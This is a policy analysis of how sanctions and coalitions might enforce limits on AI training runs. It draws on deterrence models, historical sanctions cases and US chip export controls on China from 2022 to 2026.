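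$$s=\left(\frac{C_R+C_U}{\eta}\right)^2$$

with a maximum of 1. C<sub>R</sub> and C<sub>U</sub> are the consumption that Russia and Ukraine would each expect to lose in a war, and η stands for the uncertainty between them. Mayer and colleagues chose η so that peace was certain in 1995, just after Russia had promised to respect Ukraine's borders.

The paper then uses trade data and losses from the actual war to estimate the two costs for each year. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Ukraine bought far less from Russia and so had less to lose from a break. By 2021 the estimated chance of peace had fallen to 94 percent. Because the formula squares the costs, a fall of only about 3 percent in their total is enough to produce this result.

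The next step was to add sanctions by the countries that really imposed them.

| Sanctions Russia expects | Chance of peace in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Only those already in force | 94% |
| The 2022 package, if it invades | 97.5% |
| The broader 2024 package, if it invades | Nearly 100% |
| New sanctions whether it invades or not | Slightly below 94% |

The last row is the most useful. Sanctions that apply in peace as well as war force Russia to manage without Western goods before any war, so it loses less by going to war. In the notation above, these sanctions raise q along with p. The same logic limits any threat to China over advanced chips, because Washington cannot threaten to cut off chips it already withholds.

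The other rows need more caution. The model starts with a 6 percent chance of war, so the 2024 package removes a small risk. The invasion happened, so either something unlikely occurred or the model leaves out much of what drove Putin. Drezner holds the second view and doubts that any purely economic threat would have stopped Putin. Mayer and colleagues also assume that Russia believes the threat completely. They estimate the effect of such a threat, but not whether the countries making it could have persuaded Moscow that they would bear the cost.

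### The states that never start

The best evidence for deterrence comes from countries that never started a nuclear weapons program. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat credible by writing it into law, American sanctions have discouraged countries from starting programs but have failed to halt those already under way. Leaders consider the risk of sanctions before they begin, and those who depend on the United States for trade or protection decide against it. Washington therefore sanctions only isolated countries with little to lose, and this selection effect makes sanctions look ineffective.

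Miller supports this argument with statistics on countries from 1950 to 2000 and with studies of South Korea and Taiwan. It is still hard to prove why a country did not seek nuclear weapons. One that depends on American protection may never have wanted them, yet its dependence would make it look as if the threat of sanctions had deterred it. But the argument explains both why so many sanctions have failed and why so few states have nuclear weapons, which few other explanations do.

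*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, a later article by Miller, adds that civilian nuclear power makes a weapons program less likely to succeed unnoticed. It attracts inspectors and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. Large AI data centers full of imported chips could have both effects. But Miller's theory works best for dependent countries, and the two states most capable of breaking an AI limit are among the least dependent in the world.

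### A run can stop, but a finished model can be copied

Schelling separates acts that unfold over time from those that happen once and for all. If an invasion takes weeks, the defender can still increase the invader's losses after it begins, but it cannot deter a single irreversible act that has already happened.

Training a large AI model belongs to both categories at different times. The run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, and its owner can halt it on any day. Halting leaves the model unfinished, but developers save copies of the partly trained model and could resume later. A sender would therefore have to lift its sanctions while remaining ready to reimpose them.

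A training run produces a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file can copy it onto ordinary storage drives, and no inspector can prove that every copy is gone. Nuclear disarmament is easier to verify because warheads are physical objects that can leave a country by train. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the warheads they had inherited from the Soviet Union, which Bell et al. (2023) count among the successes of American policy. A demand to delete the weights would also ruin the sender's assurance that compliance will end the sanctions, because a target that can't prove it has complied will expect them to continue whatever it does.

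A sender could still make other demands after the run. It could ask the violator to:

- stop running the model on a large scale, which takes many chips and is easier to observe than a stored file
- keep the weights secret and refuse to sell or publish them
- train no successor
- admit inspectors to its data centers.

Most of these demands concern ongoing conduct, so sanctions could end when the conduct does. They resemble what Washington asked of India and Pakistan in 1998, and they would let the violator keep its model. If it had already published the weights, the first two demands would achieve very little. The sanctions' only remaining purpose would be what Schelling calls reprisal, which cannot undo the act but can make it a net loss and discourage the next government from trying.

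Completing the run therefore weakens the sender's motive as well as the target's. Suppose an embargo would cost the sender 8 and bring it a benefit, R, of 10, half of which comes from the chance of preventing the model's completion. While the run continues, the sender gains by imposing the embargo. Once the run ends, R falls to 5, which is less than the cost, and the sender would rather drop the matter. A violator that understands this will hurry to finish the run and hide it for as long as it can.

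The chance of sanctions, p, is the chance that the sender finds the violation multiplied by the chance that it then acts. If inspectors have a 90 percent chance of finding a run early and the sender would then act 80 percent of the time, p is 72 percent. If they have the same chance of finding it, but only after it has finished, and the sender would then act 30 percent of the time, p falls to 27 percent. The threat would then not deter a country that values the run at 4 and would lose 10 under sanctions, because its expected loss would be only 2.7.

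Sanctions also take time to hurt. An embargo on new chips doesn't affect chips already installed, so a country could finish a three-month training run before it felt any shortage. Cutting off rented computing power works at once, but only against a country that rents it from abroad. The members of an agreement would do better to detect a run while the violator was still gathering chips and building the data center. At that stage the violator, like South Korea, would only have to cancel a plan.

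Altman and Miller point out that a state can set its "red line" for a nuclear program at enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one, and that the other side can exploit any of these limits. A rule against large data centers would apply earlier than a rule against large training runs and so give the members more warning, but it would also forbid buildings that have many lawful uses. A rule that applied only to the run would invite what Schelling calls salami tactics. In his example, a child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with bare feet in it, then stands up, then wades. A government could likewise exceed the limit by a few percent, or split one large run into several smaller ones, to see whether anyone considered that serious enough for an embargo.

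## Economic models of sanctions coalitions: who bears the cost and who is compensated

Most of the models so far have a single sender, but no single state could cut a central AI producer off from everything it needs. A state that broke an AI agreement would look for other suppliers and customers, and it would take a coalition to stop it from finding them. The target will fear a coalition only if it expects the members to stay together.

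### Why partners help and why they leave

Chowdhry, Hinz and colleagues (2023), in *Brothers in Arms*, borrow a thought experiment from the economist Paul Krugman to explain what partners add to sanctions. If one of two countries in the middle of Europe sanctions the other, the target can trade with its neighbors instead. If the same two countries were alone on Mars, the target would have nobody else to trade with. Each state that joins a coalition leaves the target with one fewer alternative trading partner.

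Staying out of a coalition can be profitable for the same reason. Ghironi, Kim and Ozhan built a model with three economies: the states sanctioning Russia, Russia itself, and a third group made up of China, India and Turkey. If the third group keeps trading with Russia, Russia loses less and the third group gains. According to Iacoviello's summary, coordinated sanctions cause large losses because they cut off this trade. In the model, stopping the gas trade hurts the sanctioning states more than Russia, while stopping trade in manufactured goods hurts Russia more.

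Even a state that wants the target to comply may free ride, leaving other states to impose sanctions while it keeps its own trade and still shares the political benefit.

Free riding spreads through a sanctions coalition because each departure weakens the sanction, giving the remaining members less reason to keep giving up trade for it. In the 1980 grain embargo, Argentina abandoned an early promise of restraint when Moscow offered it 25 percent more than the market price. Drezner (2000) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* that this encouraged Australia and then Canada to sell more too.

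### Three states and a payment

Suppose states A, B and C would each gain 5 from enforcing an AI agreement, and sanctions will work only if all three take part. A is the target's main supplier, so A would lose 8, while B and C would lose 2 each.

| State | Gain from enforcement | Cost of sanctions | Net result without payments | Net result if B and C each pay A 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 8 | −3 | 0 |
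| B | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |

The three together would gain 15 and lose 12, so enforcement is worthwhile for the group. But A will refuse unless the others pay it at least 3, and a target that knows this can ignore the threat. B and C could together pay up to 6 without losing overall, so a deal is possible.

They could still fail to reach an agreement. B and C would each like the other to pay. A has reason to exaggerate its losses, and if it holds out for 7 it will get nothing. Timing is also a problem, because B and C may stop paying if A breaks with its customer first, and A may keep the money and go on selling if they pay first. The obvious solution is for an institution to hold the money and release it as A's sales stop.

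If sanctions would work without C, C has another reason to leave. It would get 5 by staying out and only 1.5 by taking part and paying its share.

A fund that the members set up before any violation has an advantage over aid arranged afterwards, because the target can see it. If the fund convinces the target that A would act, the target complies and the money goes unspent.

### The leader's sacrifice

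Usually one state leads the sanctions and wins over the others with threats or side payments. Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, argues that the leader's partners, like the target, must find its threats and promises credible. They are more likely to do so if the leader has chosen sanctions that are costly to itself or has committed itself through an international institution, because backing out would then be embarrassing. Across 99 sanctions cases after 1945, cooperation tended to be broader when the leader's own measures were costly to it.

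In the pipeline dispute, a case study in *Coercive cooperation* (Martin 1992), the United States led the sanctions but sacrificed too little, since it kept selling grain to Moscow.

Another possible explanation for the correlation is that when a target has done something outrageous, governments are more willing to accept heavy costs and also find partners more easily. Martin also points out that the data can't include disputes in which every state waited for another to lead and none did. This could easily happen if the United States broke an AI agreement, since it has led such coalitions more often than any other state.

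### Do coalitions succeed more often?

For a long time, the data suggested that cooperation among senders did not make sanctions more successful. At least four studies, mostly based on the cases collected by Hufbauer and his colleagues, found the least cooperation in the sanctions that succeeded. Drezner tested several explanations. One was that senders look for partners mainly in the hardest disputes, but cooperation was not significantly more common in territorial disputes or against hostile states. Another was that smugglers undo the sanctions, but this can't have been the main problem because the target's losses rose with the level of cooperation.

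Of the explanations tested, the evidence supported only backsliding, in which targets hold out because they expect governments to leave the coalition. More cooperation was associated with smaller concessions when no international organization backed the sanctions, and with larger concessions when one did. The estimates also imply that coalitions with such backing did better than a state acting alone only if cooperation was fairly broad. Only 24 cases had this backing, so this result is rough.

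In the same regressions, sanctions that cost the leader more won smaller concessions, which complicates Martin's advice. Accepting higher costs may attract partners but also make the target doubt that the leader can sustain the sanctions.

In the larger TIES dataset, the target gave in fully or partly in 170 of 335 multilateral disputes with a known outcome (51 percent) and 214 of 689 unilateral ones (31 percent). Morgan and colleagues treat the European Union as one sender when it adopts a common policy, so some cases counted as unilateral may involve coalitions. The gap doesn't prove that partners make sanctions succeed, since governments may prefer to join sanctions they expect to work.

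The threats and minor disputes in TIES may account for some of the disagreement with the older data. Navin Bapat and T. Clifton Morgan's study of an earlier version of TIES offers another reason. It found that the advantage of coalitions depends on how many issues are in dispute and whether an international institution is involved, according to Poliscidata's *New Data Suggests Multilateral Sanctions Often Outperform Unilateral Ones*. If there are several demands, the target can satisfy one member and leave the others to continue the sanctions without that member. Members of an AI agreement would have a single demand, provided they could keep their other disputes with the violator separate.

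### What a trade model can estimate

Chowdhry and colleagues estimated how much each partner adds to sanctions and how much it loses, which success rates can't show. They studied the sanctions on Iran in 2012 and on Russia in 2014, after it annexed Crimea. They first measured how far the sanctions had reduced trade in each sector, allowing for how much each pair of countries normally traded. They then converted each reduction into the tariff that would have had the same effect, and put these tariffs into a model of the world economy in which buyers choose the cheapest supplier and wages and prices adjust.

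The results are changes in welfare, roughly what a country's people can afford to consume. The table shows Russia's loss under the actual sanctions and three hypothetical versions.

| Measures | Imposed by the actual coalition | Imposed by every country |
|---|---|---|
| Those of 2014 | 1.44% | 2.49% |
| Complete embargo | 8.81% | 15.24% |

If the existing coalition members had stopped all trade with Russia, they would have hurt Russia far more than by recruiting the rest of the world. The 2014 sanctions left out most of Russia's oil and gas business, so the members had plenty more to withhold, but they would also have lost much more by withholding it.

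On average, a country's sanctions did 12 percent more damage to Russia when the other coalition members were already imposing sanctions than when it acted alone. They also cost the country 4.5 percent less. With fewer customers, Russian firms have to cut their prices, which makes the remaining trade cheaper for the members.

Acting together raised the damage to Iran by 20 percent, but also raised the coalition members' own losses by about 15 percent. The sanctions included an oil embargo, and the members were all trying to buy the same replacement oil. States that gave up Chinese gallium at the same time would probably face a similar problem.

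China would have been the most valuable new partner. If it had joined in 2014, Russia's loss would have risen by about 22 percent, while China's loss would have been only 0.024 percent. This estimate depends heavily on the model. Chowdhry and colleagues acknowledge that Mahlstein and colleagues, using a different model, found that China's participation would barely hurt Russia and that China and its partners would lose a good deal. Neither estimate includes what China would lose politically by sanctioning a friendly neighbor.

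### Small countries with large bills

The burden of the 2014 sanctions fell mainly on Russia's neighbors. Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia were among the coalition members that lost the most relative to their size, although their sanctions did little damage to Russia. The United States did more damage to Russia than almost any other member did, at little cost to itself. In *New Study Reveals the Costs of Sanctions* (Bartsch 2024), the economist Joschka Wanner suggests that other states should join in place of the small ones. That would be efficient, but the Baltic states are unlikely to want to leave because they have more to fear from Russia than most members do.

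The alternative is to compensate the members that lose proportionally more. A $4.9 billion fund would have given every member the same percentage loss, though the margin of error is wide. The United States would have paid in $2.7 billion, and Lithuania would have received 0.65 percent of its national output.

The payments that equalize losses can differ from those needed to keep each state in the coalition. In the three-state example, equal losses would mean 4 each, so A would receive 4 when 3 would be enough. A Baltic government that wanted the sanctions anyway might need no compensation.

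The sanctions that followed the 2022 invasion were much harsher. *Do Sanctions Backfire?* (Rios, Barba and Gianmoena, 2026) estimated what prices and output in 42 sanctioning countries would have been if they had not imposed sanctions. It found no reliable sign of lower output per person, but consumer prices rose by about 7.5 percent relative to the estimated path. Part of this rise was catching up, since prices had been below that path before the invasion and were only about 2 percent above it afterwards.

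Countries that had bought more Russian energy did worse. A one-standard-deviation increase in dependence went with a further price rise of 2.2 percentage points and almost a percentage point less growth each year. Rios and colleagues can't separate the effects of the sanctions from those of Russia's cuts in gas supply, but a government deciding whether to join a coalition has to expect retaliation as well.

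### Bidding for the bystander

A coalition may also want to pay non-member states, and the target can pay them too. *Bystander on the Fence* (Morgan and Xia, 2026) models this contest using the trade in Russian crude oil. The coalition wants to make Russia poorer, and Russia wants to prevent that. India and China, which the model treats as one buyer, can side with either or act alone.

| What India and China do | Russia's loss of welfare |
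|---|---|
| Cooperate with Russia | 0.87% |
| Act alone | Up to 1.45% |
| Join the coalition | Up to 2.15% |

The first row best fits the actual trade flows and the discount on Russian oil. Russia would have lost about 70 percent more if India and China had acted only in their own interest, because they would have used their power as the main remaining buyers to push the price down further. Morgan and Xia think a better offer from the coalition could have had the same effect.

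The coalition has a reason to offer little, though, because it is also a large buyer, and moderate sanctions can lower the price it pays for Russian oil and even leave it better off. A coalition that does fairly well alone won't pay much for help, and the bystander knows it. In the model, the coalition often prefers to lose the bidding for India and China. It offers them just enough to force Russia to offer more, and Russia's payment to them imposes some of the loss that the sanctions are meant to impose.

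Payments also change how high a tariff each participant imposes. To reduce Russia's welfare by 1.3 percent when money is almost useless for compensating India and China, the coalition needs a tariff of around 150 percent, while India and China will accept one of only about 20 percent. If money can compensate them perfectly, the coalition, India and China can all charge about 40 percent. The model covers one commodity and leaves out alliances and military threats, but a similar problem would arise in keeping chip equipment from a violator, because states outside the agreement could sell to the violator and it could reward them for doing so.

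### From the League to the European Union

The League of Nations' founding document promised compensation to members that imposed sanctions, who were to support one another and keep each other's losses as small as possible. When Italy invaded Ethiopia, members instead limited their losses by leaving oil out of the sanctions, which helped Italy more than it helped them.

Besides fearing the cost, they doubted that an oil embargo would work without the United States, which was outside the League and produced more than half of the world's oil. In February 1936 the League's experts calculated that an embargo would leave Italy short of oil in about three and a half months if American sales stayed at their normal level. Italian troops were in the Ethiopian capital by May, and the League ended the sanctions in July. Iacoviello adds that the slow escalation gave Italy time to prepare. The Italian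 government asked citizens to donate their gold wedding rings.

Yugoslavia suffered badly because Italy had been its main export market. Other League members offered to buy more Yugoslav goods, but not nearly enough to make up for the loss. Germany, which had left the League, took over much of the trade and gained influence in Yugoslavia as a result.

Article 50 of the United Nations Charter gives a state that suffers special economic problems because of Security Council measures the right to consult the Council about them, but no right to compensation. Twenty-one states asked for help under this article after the Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990. Jordan and Turkey did receive large payments, mainly because rich governments wanted to keep them in the coalition. Article 50 would not help states hurt by sanctions against China or the United States, since either could veto Council sanctions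 against itself.

European Union sanctions require every member's consent, so a member with a lot to lose can demand an exemption. In June 2022 the EU agreed to ban Russian crude oil delivered by sea but exempted oil delivered by pipeline, because Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic are landlocked. It also planned to spend up to €2 billion on other ways of supplying such countries. The Czech Republic helped expand a pipeline from Italy and stopped buying Russian oil in 2025. Hungary and Slovakia kept buying the cheaper Russian oil under the exemption, which had no end date.

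The same disagreement returned when American sanctions on the Russian oil companies Rosneft and Lukoil took effect on November 21, 2025. *U.S. Sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil* (Perrotta Berlin and Le Coq, 2025) describes the EU's difficulty as putting real pressure on Russia without splitting its own members. The United States exempted Hungary for a year. An AI agreement could also allow exemptions, but they would have to expire and exclude any good the violator could not replace, even though the state supplying that good would have the strongest case for an exemption.

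### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU has a different tool for cases where a foreign power singles out one member. In 2021 China blocked imports from Lithuania after Lithuania let Taiwan open a representative office with "Taiwanese" in its name. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since December 2023, allows the whole bloc to respond to such pressure by imposing tariffs, restricting services and investment, or excluding foreign companies from public contracts.

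Under the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has about four months to examine a case. The member states then decide whether it is coercion, by a majority of at least 55 percent of them with 65 percent of the population, so no single government can veto the law's use. The EU then negotiates, and it imposes countermeasures only if the negotiations fail. The law doesn't compensate Lithuania for its lost exports, but it raises the economic cost of coercing Lithuania.

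The first serious debate about using the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument concerned the United States. On January 17, 2026, President Trump threatened eight European countries with a 10 percent tariff from February 1, rising to 25 percent in June, unless Denmark agreed to sell Greenland. Six of the eight were EU members. President Macron of France wanted the EU to activate the instrument, but most other governments preferred to negotiate first. The EU could also threaten a more familiar measure, the tariffs on €93 billion of American goods that it had prepared during an earlier dispute and then suspended.

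Trump withdrew the threat on January 21, after talks with the head of NATO. The EU extended the suspension of its own tariffs and never activated the instrument. American share prices had fallen sharply the day before, and Trump had met resistance in Congress, so it is hard to say how much the prospect of European retaliation contributed. The episode shows that European governments were willing to discuss restricting American technology companies when an ally threatened a member's territory, but that most of them were reluctant to begin.

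The EU could not use its Anti-Coercion Instrument to punish the United States for a prohibited training run, because breaking an AI agreement is not economic coercion. The instrument could apply if the Netherlands stopped ASML from supplying machines for American chip plants and the United States threatened Dutch exports to reverse that decision. The rest of the EU could then treat the threat as coercion and join the Dutch in confronting the United States, though it might not share the lost sales. The procedure might take longer than the training run, so the Dutch government would need to know beforehand that enough member states would vote to use the instrument.

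Taiwan and South Korea have no such bloc to support them. A fund could compensate them for some of their lost chip sales, but both rely on the United States for military protection, and the other members of an AI agreement could not easily make up for the loss of that protection.

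## Controls on AI chips as a test of cheaper, narrower sanctions

A sender can make an expensive embargo believable by paying coalition members for their losses, or it can choose a sanction that costs them little. For example, it could withhold only a few goods that the target can't replace and continue the rest of their trade. The sender would lose only the sales of those goods, so the target should find the threat easier to believe.

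Governments already narrow their sanctions for reasons other than credibility. Iacoviello explains that they turned to "smart" sanctions on particular people and companies in the 1990s, largely because the embargo on Iraq had caused civilians so much suffering. Greater credibility would be an extra benefit of narrowing sanctions.

### When a narrow sanction works better

Halving a sanction in the earlier example made it more credible but less effective, because it halved both sides' losses. A narrow sanction improves on this only if it cuts the sender's losses by more than the target's. The table again assumes that the target thinks the sender's benefit from acting, R, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10.

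| Sanction | Target's loss | Sender's cost | Chance of sanctions | Target's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad embargo | 20 | 9 | 10% | 2 |
| Cutoff of one good the target can't replace | 6 | 1 | 90% | 5.4 |
| Cutoff of one good the target can replace | 2 | 1 | 90% | 1.8 |
| Cutoff of one irreplaceable good, with broad retaliation | 8 | 7 | 30% | 2.4 |

If the violation is worth 4 to the target, only the second sanction would stop it. For this to work, the sender must control most of the supply and the target must have no substitute. The target must also keep its retaliation equally narrow, which is the only one of these conditions the sender can't arrange.

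AI chips meet the first condition better than almost any other good, since American companies design most of them. It is less certain that they meet the second, because a Chinese developer that can't legally import chips can smuggle them or rent them in another country. It can also reduce the computing power it needs through distillation, or training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The third condition has failed once, when China responded to an expansion of the controls in December 2024 by banning exports of several minerals to the United States.

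### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export licensing office, issued the first controls on October 7, 2022. American companies needed a license to sell China the most powerful AI chips, computers containing them, and many of the machines that make advanced chips. The limit depended on how fast a chip computed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia kept selling in China by slowing its chips' data exchange. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by dropping the data-exchange test. Nvidia then designed the H20, which computed slowly enough to stay under the new limits.

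From November 2023, sellers also needed a license to supply Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this requirement last May. In December 2024, BIS tightened the rules on chipmaking equipment again and added controls on high-bandwidth memory. A month later, its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set out worldwide licensing for AI chips and the first controls on the weights of advanced closed models.

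President Trump took office that same month. Over the next year his administration reversed several controls, including some of its own. Gibson Dunn's *International Trade 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) describes most of these reversals.

| Control | What it restricted | Start | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | AI chips and model weights, worldwide | January 2025 | Dropped in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect |
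| H20 license | Nvidia's H20 chip | April 2025 | Sales allowed again from July 2025 |
| Chip-design software license | Software from three companies | May 2025 | Removed in July 2025 |
| Affiliates Rule | Companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones | September 2025 | Suspended for a year in November 2025 |
| Near-automatic refusal of licenses for the H200 and similar chips | Nvidia's H200 and its equivalents | October 2022 for this class of chip | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |

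The Affiliates Rule may have covered another 20,000 Chinese companies. After about six weeks, BIS suspended it until November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

In return for the H20 reversal, Nvidia agreed in August 2025 to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from selling the chip in China. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20. That December, Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the H200, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing performance, by the measure used in the export rules.

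The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned Trump's decision on the H200 into a regulation. For each chip model, exporters can ship China at most half the number they have shipped to American customers, and they must certify that the Chinese orders won't delay American ones. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first. The buyer must also screen anyone who uses them remotely.

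Chinese companies could still rent more powerful chips in data centers abroad, such as in Malaysia. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS restricted this from November 19, 2026. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance. About 570 of the most powerful chips covered by the January rule, which score up to 21,000 units each, would reach that limit. Data centers already above the limit have 90 days to get a license. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a license too, unless the buyer is an American company. The interim final rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after the administration said it would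 not enforce it.

### What the controls cost the sender

The H20 license requirement shows how much a sudden control can cost one company. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the government told it on April 9 that it needed a license (Nvidia, 2025). It then could not ship another $2.5 billion and took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments, in a quarter when its total revenue was $44.1 billion. Nvidia expected to lose a further $8 billion in H20 sales the next quarter, according to Fortune's *Nvidia manages sales beat despite China restrictions hanging over AI chip giant* (2025).

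The Decoder's *Nvidia posts record sales but China sanctions take a multibillion dollar toll* reports that the restriction reduced Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, from 71.3 percent to 61 percent. Nvidia's shares still rose more than 4 percent after it announced these results, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang decries US export curbs*.

In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia earned a net income of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion. An $8 billion loss would be about 7 percent of that revenue and less than a seventh of its growth over the previous year. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that the company forecast $130 billion for the following quarter without assuming any revenue from data center chips in China.

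The $8 billion probably understates Nvidia's lost sales, because Chinese demand would have grown as well. Without the new license requirement, H20s would have brought in about 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the spring of 2025. If they and their successors had kept that share, Nvidia would now be losing about $21 billion a quarter. But this assumes Nvidia could have made the extra chips. When factories are full, a chip that a Chinese company can't buy goes to someone else, and the January rule protected American orders, which suggests officials expected shortages. The true loss is between almost nothing and $21 billion a quarter. Even the higher figure is less than 0.3 percent of American economic output, and part of it is due to China discouraging purchases.

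Foreign companies also bear some of the cost, so a sanction that is narrow for the United States can still be a serious matter for a Malaysian cloud company. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia told data center customers abroad to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. The hourly price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in November, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). The new rule may have contributed, since Asian data centers were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

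### Why Washington relaxed controls it could afford

A low national cost was not enough to sustain these controls, partly because the losses fell on very few companies. Eight billion dollars is trivial for the United States but a lot for one company in one quarter. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, criticized the H20 restriction in May 2025 while praising Trump's "vision" and saying he trusted the president. No comparable advocate spoke for the benefits of slower Chinese AI development, whatever they are worth. Wheat farmers and aircraft makers had a similar advantage in 1994, when Clinton gave up his conditions on trade with China.

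Retaliation explains the chip-design software case better. The United States removed that restriction as part of a trade deal in July 2025, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly linked the decision to China's agreement to loosen its controls on rare-earth exports. The three software companies' lost sales were a small part of the dispute's cost. The sender's cost, c<sub>S</sub>, has to include the cost of the target's retaliation, so a control on a few products can cost the sender much more than the lost sales.

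Fear of retaliation explains the H200 decision less well. Trump announced it after the two countries had reached a truce and China had suspended its ban on mineral exports to the United States, although he may have wanted to protect the truce. The revenue-sharing deals explain the decisions on both chips more directly. A 15 percent share of $8 billion in quarterly sales would bring the government $1.2 billion, and a 25 percent share would bring $2 billion. These sums are small relative to the federal budget, but they gave the administration a benefit it could point to when it allowed the sales. They also give the government a direct financial interest in trade that it might later have to threaten to stop, which could make that threat less credible.

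Officials may also have come to think the controls were less useful. Gibson Dunn suggests that China's continued progress in AI helped persuade the administration to put more effort into spreading American technology abroad. In the model's terms, this would be a fall in R, and a low cost isn't enough to sustain a sanction when the sender no longer sees much benefit in it.

The November 2026 rule is further evidence that cost was not decisive. The government tightened the controls even though Nvidia had at least as much to lose as in 2025. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) links the timing to the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections and to pressure from politicians who favor a harder line on China. Within days of the rule taking effect, Trump was lobbying Nvidia to bring back its former chief executive, Huang, one of the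 best-known American supporters of selling advanced chips to China. Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington can afford these controls but still be unsure how long any of them will last.

### What happened to Chinese AI

The best evidence that the restrictions hurt comes from companies that rely on foreign computing power. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power overseas.

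Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 and missed the date. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' improving safeguards against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The two obstacles reinforce each other, because a developer that can't copy from American models needs more computing power to make up for it. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also treats the two as a combined problem. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag behind competitors at up to nine months.

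These are forecasts, mostly from the first two weeks of the rule. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, had estimated that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented overseas data centers by the end of 2027, and another 7 percent from smuggled chips. A developer that lost a third of its computing power would take 50 percent longer to complete the same training run. Moonshot's forecast of a doubling implies a loss of about half its computing power, if computing power alone determines its schedule. A loss that large is plausible for a company that relies heavily on rented chips, but it is not a good estimate for the whole country.

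Chinese developers can also adapt. In late November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on a model with 750 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The company says a new design lets the new model match models with two to three trillion parameters. Smuggling may also become more attractive. In November 2025 the US Justice Department charged four people with sending about 800 advanced chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, according to Gibson Dunn. That would be enough for a useful cluster, but it is a tiny fraction of what a leading developer uses.

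The effect could also spread beyond the companies that lose access. Iacoviello cites a study of the 2014 American sanctions that cut some Russian companies off from foreign lenders. Other Russian companies then found it harder to borrow and shrank more than the sanctioned ones. If Chinese developers that had rented chips abroad now compete for domestic ones, smaller companies that never used a foreign data center may be the first to run short.

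### A sanction with nothing to concede

The United States has not named a policy that China could change to get the controls lifted, so none of this shows whether China would change one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. It contains no demand on the Chinese government, so the controls are mainly a means of denying China the technology.

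Washington mostly imposed the controls without first making a conditional threat, so they can't show that a target would believe a narrow threat and comply. They show only that the United States will sometimes impose a restriction that costs it little.

The chip-design software dispute is closer to coercion, since the United States lifted its restriction in exchange for relief from controls that China had recently imposed in the same trade war. But both sides gave up only new restrictions and returned roughly to where they had been, which is weaker evidence of successful coercion than a target abandoning a policy it valued for its own sake.

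What a government should sell also depends on whether its goal is denial or coercion. If it only wants to slow Chinese AI, it should restrict rented chips along with exported ones, but if it wants leverage, it might prefer to let Chinese companies rent so that they come to depend on computing power it can cut off at once. When Washington restricted rentals in November 2026, it gave up some of what it could have threatened to withhold later.

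In its January 2026 rule, BIS changed the default for H200-class chips from refusing licenses to considering each application. The members of an AI agreement could also change defaults to enforce a limit on training. They could approve licenses by default while a country obeyed the limit, then refuse them by default once inspectors reported a violation. The violator would know what to do to get its supply back. The arrangement would be more convincing if the members agreed not to change the default over unrelated trade disputes.

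### Whether a narrow sanction hurts enough

Even a fully credible narrow sanction can't deter a violation that is worth more to the target than the sanction's harm. In the first table, the target loses 6 if it is cut off from one irreplaceable good, so a violation worth 7 would be worthwhile even if the target were certain of the sanction. The target would lose 20 under the broad embargo, but it doesn't expect the sender to impose it.

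Starting with a narrow sanction and adding others over time would give the target time to prepare, as slow escalation did for Italy in 1935 and Russia after 2014. The American chip controls have also grown in steps, which gave Huawei time to prepare. A coalition that planned to escalate would do better to announce the whole sequence in advance and move through it quickly.

Narrow sanctions would also be harder to use against the United States. A general cutoff of advanced AI chips would be the fastest way to hurt American developers, but it would be costly for Taiwan. Refusing to sell lithography machines to chip plants in the United States would cost the Netherlands less, but most American AI chips come from Taiwan, so developers might not notice the effect for years.

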